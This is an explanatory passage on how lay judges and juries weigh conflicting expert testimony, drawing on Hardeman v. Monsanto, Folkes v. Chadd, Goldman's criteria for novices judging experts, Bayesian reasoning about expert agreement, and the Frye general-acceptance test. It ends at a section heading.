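# How lay courts evaluate expert testimony they cannot check

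## Judges, juries and expert witnesses

Courts allow expert witnesses to give opinions, as well as report observed facts, because of their special knowledge or training. Judges and jurors usually lack that training, and they often hear two experts who cannot both be right. A 2019 federal trial in California is a typical case.

Edwin Hardeman used the weedkiller Roundup from the 1980s until 2012. Early in 2015 doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, and he sued the manufacturer, Monsanto. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts the evidence in *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2021). Hardeman's experts testified that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, had caused the cancer. Some drew on studies of human populations, animals and cells. Others used differential diagnosis, in which a physician lists the possible causes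 of an illness, rules out those the evidence does not support and picks the most likely of the rest. Monsanto's experts answered that little evidence links glyphosate to cancer in people. They said Hardeman's lymphoma either came from the hepatitis C virus, a well-established cause of the disease that he had carried for 25 to 40 years, or had no known cause. Doctors can find no cause in roughly 70 per cent or more of cases.

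Official bodies disagreed too, partly because they asked different questions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but it asked only whether the chemical can cause cancer under some circumstances, not how large the risk is at the doses people are exposed to. The US Environmental Protection Agency considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in humans.

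The jury found that Roundup had been a "substantial factor" in Hardeman's illness. It awarded him about $5.3 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, cut to $20 million. Chhabria later wrote that "the metaphorical jury is still out" on whether glyphosate causes the disease (quoted in Hans, 2025, *Juries Judging Science*). In December 2021, a jury in San Bernardino County, California, decided that Roundup had not caused Donnetta Stephens's lymphoma (Claims Journal, 2021). According to *Toxic (Re)Tort*, a case tracker run by the law firm Alston & Bird, the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that federal pesticide law overrides a state-law claim that Monsanto should have warned of cancer on its label. The ruling undercuts such lawsuits but does not settle whether Roundup causes cancer.

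### Who decides what

England, the United States and Australia share the common-law tradition, in which the parties' lawyers choose and question the witnesses. The judge rules on the law, decides which evidence the jurors may hear and instructs them on the questions they must answer. The jurors decide the disputed facts. In a trial without a jury, as in most civil cases in England and Australia, the judge also decides the facts. "Factfinder" means either a jury or a judge sitting alone.

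An expert's opinion goes through two separate decisions before a verdict. The judge first decides its admissibility, meaning whether the factfinder may hear it. The party offering the evidence, called the proponent, has to show that it qualifies. If the judge admits it, the factfinder decides its weight, or how much it counts. In Hardeman's case, Chhabria called it a "very close question" whether the reasoning of Hardeman's experts was good enough to put before jurors. He admitted three experts on the general link between glyphosate and cancer, and the jurors could then believe them or not. He also chose which outside assessments the jurors saw. He let them learn how the international agency had classified glyphosate but kept out the report that explained why, and he admitted the conclusions of three regulators while excluding others as repetitive.

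Federal judges in the western states can use the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *Opinion Evidence, Expert Witness*, to tell jurors that they may accept or reject an expert's opinion and give it "as much weight as you think it deserves", considering the witness's training, the reasons offered and the rest of the evidence. California's state courts take a similar approach. The notes in Justia's *CACI No. 219. Expert Witness Testimony*, the state's own instruction, quote a ruling that once a witness has shown sufficient knowledge, the degree of that knowledge bears more on the weight of the testimony than on its admissibility. A doctor with a modest knowledge of toxicology may therefore be allowed to testify about a poison, leaving the other side's lawyer to show the jury how limited that knowledge is.

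### Why experts may give opinions

An ordinary witness may generally testify only to what he or she saw and heard. The English judge John Vaughan gave the classic reason in 1670, that a witness swears to what he has seen and heard, while a juror swears to what he can "infer and conclude" from it. Aizenman quotes him in *Persons of Skill and Matters of Opinion*, a history of expert witnesses in eighteenth-century England. A bystander can tell the jurors how fast the car was going and where it stopped, but they can decide without the bystander's help whether the driver was careless.

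American courts have slightly relaxed the rule that only experts may give opinions. Federal Rule of Evidence 701, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VII. Opinions and Expert Testimony* (2011), lets an ordinary witness give an opinion that is based on the witness's own perception, helps the factfinder and requires no specialised knowledge. The drafters' notes, reprinted by the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2023), limit such opinions to reasoning "familiar in everyday life". A witness with personal experience of a drug may say that a powder looked like it, but would have to qualify as an expert to explain how the drug is manufactured.

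Experts are exempt from the restriction because jurors cannot draw the inference unaided. An expert need not have observed anything connected with the dispute. Nobody saw Hardeman's cancer begin, so his experts reasoned backwards from medical records and published studies. In return, courts scrutinize expert testimony more closely. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces sets out the current wording of Rule 702, under which the proponent must persuade the judge that the expert's knowledge will more likely than not help the factfinder, and must meet further conditions on the quality of the work behind the opinion. Imwinkelried (2025), in *The Continuing Battle over the Epistemology of Lay and Expert Testimony*, points out that these requirements give lawyers a strong incentive to present a witness as a lay witness where they can. By his account, experts still appear at the vast majority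 of American trials.

### Standards of proof and cross-examination

In a civil case, the party making a claim must usually prove it by a preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit has judges tell jurors that this means "more probably true than not true". If the two sides seem exactly balanced, the party with the burden loses. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden that courts generally refuse to express as a number. American judges often describe it as proof that leaves jurors firmly convinced, and English judges tell jurors that they must be sure. The same expert opinion, believed to the same degree, can therefore be enough to win a civil claim but not enough to convict a defendant.

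The civil standard also explains how Hardeman could win a case whose judge thought the science unsettled. The jurors had to decide which account was more probable on the evidence in front of them, and they could not wait for better studies. Haack (2003), in *Trials & tribulations*, traces much of the friction between courts and scientists to the fact that courts want a final answer to each case while scientists keep revising their answers as new evidence arrives.

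Cross-examination is the traditional safeguard against a bad witness. After one side's lawyer questions a witness, the opposing lawyer questions the same witness, usually in a way that suggests the answer. That lawyer may ask an expert about fees, earlier testimony for similar clients, contrary studies or assumptions that the facts do not support. The opposing side may then call its own expert.

People have long disputed how much cross-examination can achieve against an expert, and the justices of the Supreme Court split over it in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas death-penalty case. Psychiatrists had told the sentencing jury that the defendant would be dangerous in future. The American Psychiatric Association informed the Court that two out of three such predictions are wrong. Justice White, for the majority, left jurors to weigh the testimony with the help of cross-examination and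 opposing witnesses. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought it extremely unlikely that this process would "cut through the facade of superior knowledge". They disagreed about whether jurors can recognise a flaw in an expert's reasoning once a lawyer has pointed it out. Jurors can easily recognise a large fee, but it is harder for them to recognise an unsuitable statistical model, particularly when the witness replies confidently that the model is standard.

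### Trials that the judge leads

Lawyers call the common-law system adversarial because the parties conduct a contest while the factfinder listens. In France, Germany and many other countries, the judge leads the inquiry, in a system usually called inquisitorial. The judge decides what to investigate, leads the questioning of witnesses and, when a technical question comes up, appoints an expert, often from an official list. The parties can question that expert and criticise the report, sometimes with advice from a specialist they pay themselves.

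This removes one difficulty of the Roundup trial, since the judge normally starts from one report instead of two contradictory ones. But the judge still cannot test the report, and may have less warning that another competent specialist would have written a different one.

### How the parties came to supply the experts

In the past, English courts sometimes found expertise themselves, by choosing jurors who already knew the subject or by having the judge take advice. Times Higher Education's *Silt deposits scientists in key position near bench* (2005), a review of the historian Tal Golan's book *Laws of Men and Laws of Nature*, describes early jurors whom courts picked for their intimate knowledge of a locality. By 1730 either party could ask for a "special jury", which in commercial disputes came to mean a jury of men with experience of trade. The earliest recorded instance of judges taking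 advice that Aizenman gives is from 1299, when medical practitioners advised a court on whether wolf meat had any medicinal value. In the eighteenth century judges consulted merchants on commerce and the masters of Trinity House, a body of senior mariners, on navigation. These advisers and special jurors answered to the court, and neither side had hired them.

Lawyers usually trace the modern expert witness to *Folkes v. Chadd*, a case about a silting harbour at Wells in Norfolk. Tidal water that spread over the salt marshes used to scour the harbour channel as it drained back out. In 1758 Sir John Turner built an embankment to turn marsh into farmland. The harbour commissioners came to believe that the embankment was depriving the channel of water and threatened to destroy the embankment, so Turner's heirs, Sir Martin Folkes and Robert Hales, sued them for trespass. According to the GENUKI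 transcription of the *Norfolk Chronicle* for 1782, the question was whether the embankment had harmed the port by reducing the quantity and force of its back water.

At the first trial, in August 1781, the landowners called an engineer, Robert Mylne, and won. The commissioners protested that they had not expected an engineer, and they obtained a second trial. Both sides then hurried to commission reports. The landowners hired John Smeaton, the most celebrated civil engineer in England, who concluded that the harbour was decaying naturally and that removing the bank would make a negligible difference, while the commissioners' engineers supported their clients' case. At the second trial, in July 1782, the judge, Henry Gould, refused to let the jury consider Smeaton's evidence, and the landowners lost. Gould considered a theory about the cause of silting mere opinion, because nobody had perceived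 that cause with the senses.

They took the ruling to the Court of King's Bench, where Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, reversed it in November 1782. Mansfield reasoned that Smeaton understood how harbours are built and why they fail, and that his conclusions rested on facts he had observed at Wells, so a jury could properly weigh them. In the words of a report printed decades later, "in matters of science no other witness can be called". A third jury still found for the commissioners in August 1783. Mansfield had ruled only that Smeaton's evidence was admissible, and the jury remained free to prefer the other engineers.

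Historians disagree about how new this was. Golan, in Aizenman's summary of his book, argues that Mansfield formalised existing practice and saw Smeaton as a gentleman whose honour bound him to the truth whoever paid him. Aizenman thinks Mansfield knew what he was approving. Inventors had been hiring rival specialists to argue over patents since the 1760s, largely without objection, and Mansfield mentioned prosecution for perjury in the *Folkes* ruling as a check on dishonest "persons of skill". The court records that Aizenman assembles make his account more persuasive, at least for patent cases. Judges still differed after the ruling over which experts to hear. In 1785 Mansfield refused to hear shipwrights on the condition of a lost ship they had never examined, but in 1790 his successor, Lord Kenyon, allowed a shipbuilder to testify about a vessel he had not helped build.

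Courts have regularly heard contradictory scientific testimony for at least two centuries, and lawyers and scientists have argued over it for at least 150 years, Golan writes in *The history of scientific expert testimony in the English courtroom*. Haack collects some American complaints about hired experts. The Supreme Court remarked in 1858 that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount". John Ordronaux wrote in the *American Journal of Insanity* in 1874 that if a litigant could pay for whatever scientific proof he needed, the public was entitled to talk of venality and perjury. Many scientists have instead blamed the courts, arguing that lawyers, judges and jurors know too little to tell good work from bad. Albert Osborn, a well-known examiner of disputed documents, defended the jury system in 1937 but held that some technical cases should never go to an untrained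 jury, Hans notes.

For most of this period, a scientific witness in America had only to show that he was qualified. Judges later began to test the testimony as well, first by asking whether it was generally accepted in its field (*Frye*, 1923) and then whether it was reliable (*Daubert*, 1993).

### What "cannot check" means

Factfinders cannot check a technical claim when they lack the training, time or data to test it. Hardeman's experts pooled the results of studies that compared people who had lymphoma with people who did not. To check that work, a juror would have needed the studies themselves and an understanding of how such studies go wrong. At Wells the obvious test was to remove the embankment and watch the harbour for some years, which no jury could do. Jurors may not make private enquiries either. Kootenai County's *Civil Jury Instructions*, from Idaho, are typical in requiring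 a verdict based solely on the evidence presented in court, and in advising jurors to judge testimony as they judge what people tell them in everyday life.

Like jurors, most judges lack the training to check scientific testimony. Hans cites a study by Christa Laser in which only 7.35 per cent of federal judges had majored in science or technology at college. Alex Kozinski, an appeal judge who had to screen scientific evidence, described judges as "certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

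A layperson can understand a claim without being able to check it. Haack expects a sensible layperson to notice signs that an expert is confused or dishonest, and to understand why neither doctors nor patients in a drug trial should know who is receiving the drug. But a layperson will hardly ever notice that an experimenter overlooked a subtle interfering factor, or that recent work has cast doubt on an accepted theory. Ordinary testimony does not present quite this problem, because jurors who did not see an accident still know from their own lives how people see, forget and lie.

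Some technical cases do not require the factfinder to check very much. Hans describes a trade-secrets trial, studied by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert, in which the chemistry appeared to baffle the jurors. Lempert judged their leanings "eminently sensible" with one exception, because a fair result did not depend on following the science as a chemist would. Jurors have less room to set the science aside in a lymphoma case, where the dispute is whether glyphosate caused the illness. They must choose between experts precisely because they do not know what the experts know, a puzzle known as the expert paradox.

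## Can a non-expert judge between experts?

### Hand's argument

The expert paradox owes its usual form to Learned Hand, later a celebrated federal judge but then a young lawyer in Albany, New York. Hand (1900), in *Historical and practical considerations regarding expert testimony*, argued that parties who put rival experts before a jury set it a task it cannot perform. A medical journal printed the paper first, and the *Harvard Law Review* followed in 1901. The argument has four premises:

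1. An expert supplies general truths drawn from specialised experience.
2. Jurors lack that experience, or the court would not need the expert.
3. When two experts contradict each other, the jurors must choose between their general truths.
4. Nobody can choose rationally between two such statements without the experience behind them.

If all four are true, jurors have no rational way to choose between contradictory experts. Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma" and considers relying on the witnesses' credibility "more of an illusion than a solution".

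According to Haack's *The Expert Witness* (2015), the earliest real expert testimony Hand could find came from a case of 1620. A woman had given birth forty weeks and nine days after her husband died, and physicians testified that the child might well be his. The jurors could count the days themselves, but they needed the physicians to tell them how long a pregnancy can last. If another physician had sworn that no pregnancy lasts that long, the jurors would have had little basis for choosing between them.

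The argument depends mostly on the premise that only experience can settle the choice, since people often judge witnesses without sharing their knowledge. A juror can test an eyewitness's account, for instance, by asking whether the light was good. Haack thinks similar checks on an expert are harder, because it takes knowledge of the subject even to tell which evidence is relevant. For example, she asks whether a child's mitochondrial disorder bears on the child's risk of a bad reaction to a vaccine, a question most jurors could not answer.

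Hand himself accepted every premise and wanted a tribunal of experts to advise the jury. Others have tried to change the question jurors face. Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, would ask them whether the relevant scientists believe a drug causes a disease, instead of whether it does. Evans (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, objects that jurors would still have to decide whose account of those beliefs to trust.

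Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, challenges Hand's assumption that specialised experience produces truths at all. Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This is believable of some testimony, such as the psychiatric predictions in *Barefoot*, but hard to believe of astronomers who predict eclipses. Where Mizrahi is right about a field, better jurors would not help, and the court should exclude the witness.

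### Education and deference

Two other replies dispute assumptions about the jurors rather than the experts' authority. In a 1993 article, *The Common Law Theory of Experts*, the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether the law expects experts to educate jurors or jurors to defer to experts. Jurors are educated if they learn enough during the trial to judge the claim themselves. They defer if they choose an expert to believe and adopt that person's view, which is rational only if someone without the experts' experience can have good grounds for preferring one expert to another. Allen and Miller favoured education, because a jury that defers hands its decision to the witness.

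An invented case shows how much experts can teach a lay court. A concrete parking garage collapses eight years after it opened, and the owner sues the company that supplied the concrete. Both sides' engineers agree that salt corroded the steel bars inside the slab. The owner's engineer blames salt in the original mix. The supplier's engineer blames road salt that dripped from cars and soaked in because the owner let the drains clog.

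The owner's engineer explains a test of whether the salt in the slab came from the road or from the concrete mix. Road salt enters from above, so a core drilled through the slab should have the most salt near the top, whereas salt from the mix should appear at every depth. The core contains about the same amount throughout. Any juror can follow this reasoning. Then the supplier's engineer testifies that the slab had cracked, and that over eight years water carried the road salt down and evened it out. To judge between the two, the jurors need to know how fast salt moves through cracked concrete, which they might learn in a long enough course but not before they have to give a verdict.

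Goldman's *Experts* (2001) offers a way to distinguish educated jurors from deferring ones. Educated jurors hold the expert's own reasons for the conclusion, while deferring jurors may only have reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than the opposing expert.

The distinction holds for any single belief, but almost every verdict rests on both kinds. Jurors who followed the core test still relied on the engineer's claim that road salt collects near the top and on a laboratory's measurements. They could do so comfortably because nobody disputed either. Deference also takes some learning, since a juror has to understand the garage dispute well enough to see that an expert on the chemistry of concrete may know nothing about drains. In practice, it matters whether the jurors understand the step on which the experts disagree or have to take it on trust.

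Courts have not chosen between having jurors defer to experts and having them weigh the experts' reasons. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction tells jurors to consider both the witness's training and the reasons the witness gave. Training is a ground for deference, but jurors can use the reasons only if they understand them. Allen (2015) cautions in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems* that knowledge is only one of the law's concerns, along with the organisation of trials, wider questions of government and the difficulty of enforcing rules. A jury that always deferred might make fewer technical mistakes, but it would give part of its public power to the professions that supply the witnesses.

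### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman set out to find what a novice facing two experts could use instead. A scientist who assesses another scientist can start from personal opinions about the subject. A novice has none, or none worth relying on, and Goldman assumes that lack of time, money or ability will keep the novice from becoming an expert before the decision is due. He lists five possible sources of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

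- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- evidence of interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement esoteric if novices cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice has never learned, but others are easy to understand, like the claim that water carried the salt down through the cracks. Novices also have trouble judging how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, which is often what the experts disagree about.

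A juror can seldom accept an expert's conclusion by following the whole argument, which Goldman calls direct justification. But the juror can notice which expert handles objections better. Suppose the owner's engineer answers the point about cracks with measurements from other cracked slabs, and adds that blocked drains would have left stains that no inspector recorded. The supplier's engineer has no answer to either point. The jurors cannot check the measurements, but they can see that only one engineer answers the other's objections, and the best explanation may be that this engineer knows more. Goldman calls accepting a conclusion on this basis indirect justification.

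How well an expert answers objections is weak evidence of whether the expert is right. A bad answer can sound like a good one to someone who cannot assess it, and an engineer may leave an objection unanswered in court only because no lawyer asked about it. Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies may be a sign of mastery, but he warns that a well-coached witness can give them without having mastered the subject. He cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay high prices for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. Jurors can reasonably give more weight to silence when the expert knew of the objection in advance and had a fair chance to answer.

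**Appraisals and credentials.** A degree or a licence means that established members of a field were satisfied with someone's grasp of its methods and basic facts. Checking for one can expose an impostor, but it rarely helps a juror choose between two real engineers. If the owner's engineer has a doctorate in concrete chemistry and the supplier's has inspected garages for thirty years, a juror would need to know something about concrete to say which qualification matters more. Haack found advertisements in the American Bar Association's journal for a neurologist "on faculty of prestigious university" and for psychiatrists who were "Harvard alumni & faculty", so lawyers on both sides can hire experts with impressive credentials. A profession may also certify its members without having much to teach them. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental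 health professionals was in serious doubt despite their many credentials.

**Interests and biases.** Novices can often find out who paid for an opinion. Goldman reports a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, since companies can choose to fund research on drugs they expect to do well. A reader should still discount a favourable company study somewhat, and give particular attention to an unfavourable one.

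In the garage case each side is paying its own engineer, so knowing about the fees does not help the jurors choose between them, but a concession does. If the supplier's engineer admits under cross-examination that the mix contained more salt than the specification allowed, the jurors have good reason to believe it, because the admission hurts the supplier. Bias throughout a field is harder to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money may habitually overstate their findings to outsiders, and in that case the colleagues who vouch for an expert have the same habit.

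**Track record.** Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers even if they could not have answered the questions themselves, because a statement that is esoteric (only specialists can judge it) can later become exoteric (anyone can). In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. People who repeatedly get such predictions right must know something that others do not. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the drug that works from thousands. Once novices have identified some experts this way, they can reasonably place some trust in the people those experts train and recommend.

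If the owner's engineer had warned five years earlier that garages built with this mix would fail, and several had since failed, the jurors would have excellent evidence of the engineer's expertise. Few witnesses have such a record, and Goldman concedes that a juror in a civil trial cannot go looking for one. Many questions disputed in court have answers that laypeople can never check. For example, nobody will ever observe what caused Hardeman's lymphoma. An expert's earlier victories in court are a poor substitute for a record of correct predictions, since they show only that other juries believed the expert.

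### Counting heads

Of Goldman's sources of evidence, agreement from other experts looks the easiest to use, and people ordinarily use it by counting the experts who agree. Goldman objects to counting with the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many of them there are. In the same way, a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four heard it from one source.

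Suppose the jurors begin undecided about whether the salt was in the mix, with odds of 1 to 1. An engineer then testifies that it was. If engineers like this one are right about such questions 80 per cent of the time, they are four times as likely to say the salt was in the mix when it was as when it was not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the testimony raises the odds fourfold to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

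If three such engineers reach the same opinion independently, each multiplies the odds by 4, giving odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98 per cent. Suppose instead that all three merely repeat the opinion of a leading authority on concrete, who is as reliable as the engineer in the first calculation. The authority's opinion multiplies the odds by 4, giving a probability of 80 per cent. The three would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

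Most real experts are somewhere in between. They read the same textbooks and journals, but they also do some thinking of their own. The weight of a second expert's agreement then depends on this ratio:

factor = (chance that the second expert agrees when the first is right) ÷ (chance that the second expert agrees when the first is wrong)

Suppose the second engineer copies the first half the time and otherwise makes an independent judgement that is right 80 per cent of the time. When the first engineer is right, the second agrees 90 per cent of the time (50 per cent from copying and 40 per cent from independent judgement). When the first is wrong, the second still agrees 60 per cent of the time (50 per cent from copying and 10 per cent from making the same mistake). The second engineer's agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, instead of 4. If a third engineer behaves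 the same way and also agrees, the odds are 4 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 9 to 1.

| How often the second and third engineers copy the first | Factor each of them adds | Odds after all three agree | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three times in four | 1.19 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| Half the time | 1.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One time in four | 2.1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Never | 4 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

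Even a little copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. When the second and third engineers copy the first only one time in four, the odds that their shared conclusion is right fall from 64 to 1 to about 18 to 1. An independent engineer repeats the first one's mistake 20 per cent of the time, but an engineer who copies one time in four repeats it 40 per cent of the time. This matters because agreement is evidence only to the extent that the engineers would have disagreed if the first had been wrong.

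Occasional disagreement does not make an expert independent either. Goldman describes a follower who shares the leader's view only 40 per cent of the time, whether that view is true or false. The ratio is then 40 ÷ 40, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence that the view is true.

In Goldman's account, experts can be independent in two ways. An expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, as when each engineer drills a core and sends it to a different laboratory. An expert may also check a colleague's reasoning for flaws the colleague missed and accept it after finding none. Three engineers who only read the same laboratory report share any errors in it.

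When experts disagree, the smaller group can outweigh the larger. Suppose five engineers who all repeat one authority blame the mix, and two independent engineers blame the road salt. The five together multiply the odds that the mix was to blame by 4, while the two divide them by 16. Jurors who started at even odds should then think it 80 per cent likely that the road salt was to blame.

Jurors rarely know how independent the experts are of one another, so it matters what they should assume. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field commonly fall under the same influences. His position is safer for a jury. He accepts, though, that a novice may have reason to expect scientists to criticise one another, and that near-unanimity in a field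 can then be strong evidence.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general and finds an illegitimate assumption in Goldman's proof. The calculation above does assume that the jurors already know how reliable the leading authority is. If they do not, and competent people chose to follow this authority when they were free to follow someone else, their choice is some evidence that the authority deserves to be followed.

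The number of experts who testify at a trial is a worse guide than the number in the field who agree, because the parties decide whom to call. Suppose the owner's lawyers consulted ten independent engineers and called three who blamed the mix. If the mix was not to blame, there was still a 32 per cent chance that at least three of the ten would say it was. If it was to blame, at least three were almost certain to say so. A juror who knew that ten engineers had been consulted, but not what the other seven said, should multiply the odds that the mix was to blame by about 3 instead of 64. That makes the probability about 76 per cent, slightly less than if one engineer had blamed the mix and had not been chosen for that opinion.

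### Brewer and intellectual due process

Scott Brewer drew a legal conclusion from the paradox in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (*Yale Law Journal*, 1998). He argued that American courts owe litigants a reasoned decision as well as due process, meaning fair procedure. He thought that lay factfinders who choose between scientists by demeanour or credentials generally fail to provide one, because these are too weakly connected to which scientist is right. Ribeiro states the underlying norm in *No Need to Toss a Coin*: an epistemically arbitrary decision, one without adequate reasons for thinking it true, is not legally justified either.

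The case against judging experts by their demeanour is strong, particularly when lawyers have chosen and rehearsed them. The case against judging them by their credentials depends on a regress. To decide whether a doctorate in concrete chemistry counts for more than thirty years of inspecting garages, jurors need expert help, and to choose that helper they must compare credentials again. Brewer concluded that whoever has the legal authority to decide a scientific dispute should also have the scientific competence to do so. This would be hard to arrange, since a judge with a chemistry degree is a layperson when the next case is about epidemiology.

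Goldman's account of track records offers a way to stop the regress. Ordinary people can see that bridges stand, eclipses happen when predicted and certain treatments work, and they can trust the institutions that train the experts. This works for fields whose results novices can observe, but much less well when the public can never check the claims, such as predictions about a prisoner whom the state then executes.

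Ribeiro accepts part of the sceptics' case. He argues that no criterion, or set of criteria, will let a non-expert choose rationally every time experts conflict, and he criticises Goldman, Brewer and others for looking for one. What makes testimony reliable varies between kinds of testimony and changes over time. This does not make every lay decision arbitrary. Jurors who prefer the only engineer whose client's money is not at stake, or the only one who tested the slab, have a reason, even if it would be useless in another trial.

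Jurors without such a reason also don't have to guess. They can treat the conflict as a tie and find against the party with the burden of proof. That is a reasoned decision about what the party has proved, though it leaves the scientific question open. But in a case like Hardeman's the injured person carries the burden, so if jurors treated every conflict between qualified experts as a tie, manufacturers would win whether or not their products had caused the illness.

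Brewer's standard also applies to judges when they decide which experts a jury may hear. Beecher-Monas argued in 2000 that many federal judges were ignoring the science in these rulings and relying on rules of convenience with little scientific justification. In her view, they were excluding uncontroversial evidence, admitting baseless evidence and denying litigants intellectual due process.

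## General acceptance: relying on the expert community

A judge who cannot assess a scientific technique can ask whether the people who understand it accept it. American judges have done this since 1923 under the general acceptance test, also called the *Frye* test after the case that introduced it. The judge defers to a whole field instead of choosing between two witnesses. The judge uses the test only to decide admissibility, and jurors still weigh any testimony that is admitted.

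### A lie detector in court

In November 1920 someone shot dead Robert Brown, a doctor and insurance company president, in the hall of his house in Washington, D.C. The following summer, police arrested James Frye for a robbery, and he confessed to killing Brown. He later withdrew the confession, saying that a detective and an acquaintance had talked him into it with promises that included a share of the reward. The historian Jill Lepore's *On Evidence* (2015) uses archives to reconstruct what happened next. Frye's two young lawyers were taking an evening course in legal psychology from William Marston, who believed he could detect lies with a blood-pressure cuff and who later created Wonder Woman. In June 1922 Marston tested Frye in jail and concluded that he was telling the truth.

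Marston theorised that lying takes an effort that telling the truth does not, and that this effort raises blood pressure. In the summary given by the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia in *Frye v. United States* (1923), a truthful person's pressure should be highest at the start, from fear of the examination, and then fall, while a liar's should rise further as the questions approach the lie.

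The trial judge, Walter McCoy, would not let Marston testify about the examination or repeat it in front of the jury. He told the lawyers that jurors decide for themselves whether a witness is truthful, and that "we do not bring experimental matters into court". He admitted spending no more than five minutes on Marston's papers. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, and McCoy sentenced him to life in prison.

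In December 1923 the appeal judges upheld McCoy's ruling in a 669-word opinion that cited no earlier case or scientific work. Frye's lawyers had argued that experts may testify on any subject that takes special study or experience to understand. The judges also required the principle or discovery from which an expert reasons to have already gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", however well qualified the witness. They held that Marston's test had not yet gained that recognition among "physiological and psychological authorities".

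Lepore suspects that fraud charges against Marston were an unstated reason for such a brief opinion. Federal agents had arrested him in March 1923, and prosecutors did not drop the charges until a month after the ruling. Nothing in the opinion confirms her guess. Her account of the trial judge, McCoy, is firmer because it rests on the transcript. McCoy complained that Marston had not ruled out other explanations for his results, as a scientist must. This is the kind of criticism that the case later taught judges to leave to experts in the field.

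### What the *Frye* judges left open

The appeal judges did not define "field" or "general acceptance". They named physiology and psychology without explaining why those two counted, or how they would have ruled if only one had accepted Marston's test.

The choice of field often decides the case. If the field consists of the people who practise a technique, they will almost always accept it, since few people make a career of a method they distrust. Evans gives the example of fingerprint identification. Examiners would defend it as reliable, while a more critical community of academic researchers would say that nobody has established its reliability. In 1987 the New Jersey Supreme Court doubted a machine for identifying voices partly because every expert who vouched for it had ties to its development. Justice Wainer Apter cites that case in her dissent from the same court's *State v. Darryl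 Nieves* (2025), a ruling on shaken baby syndrome. A wider field contains more independent critics, but also more people who know little about the technique.

Courts have not settled how much agreement among experts is enough. The New Jersey Supreme Court looks for "wide support" rather than unanimity, because every theory has some detractors. But it has also said that general acceptance requires "an extraordinarily high level of proof". A judge can therefore quote the court in support of either admitting or excluding a technique.

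In New Jersey, the party offering expert evidence can prove general acceptance through expert testimony, authoritative writings or earlier judicial opinions. Earlier opinions can be poor evidence of what experts accept. In 1997, a New Jersey appeal court admitted testimony about shaken baby syndrome partly because courts elsewhere had recognised the theory. If those courts had also relied on one another, their agreement was little better evidence than the first ruling alone.

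Another uncertainty is whether the field must accept only the expert's method or the conclusion as well. The *Frye* judges wrote about "the thing from which the deduction is made", which suggests the method. Aguiar's *An Analysis of the Frye Standard* quotes New York's test, which is whether accepted techniques, properly performed, produce results that scientists generally accept as reliable. Courts could not sensibly require acceptance of every conclusion. Chemists, for example, may agree on how to measure salt in concrete but have no collective opinion about why a particular garage collapsed. But if only the method matters, an expert can use an accepted method to reach a conclusion that most colleagues would reject.

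The same expert testimony can pass or fail depending on how generally the judge describes it. In 2018 Wyoming's supreme court, which was not applying *Frye*, upheld the diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome as an instance of differential diagnosis, a method doctors use every day. New Jersey's justices asked instead whether experts accept the specific claim that shaking alone can cause the injuries.

The *Frye* judges wrote about discoveries moving from an "experimental" to a "demonstrable" stage, so some judges apply the general acceptance test only to new techniques. This saves them from reopening settled questions, but it protects techniques that entered the courts before anyone tested them properly. A Florida appeal court held in 2006 that testimony on shaken baby syndrome needed no *Frye* hearing, and two New York trial judges refused to hold one in 2014 and 2017. New Jersey's Supreme Court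 does reopen old questions. In 1993 it approved expert testimony about how sexually abused children typically behave, including that they tend to keep the abuse secret and retract true accusations. In 2018 it excluded nearly all of this testimony because it came from clinical observation that nobody had tested systematically.

### Where *Frye* survives

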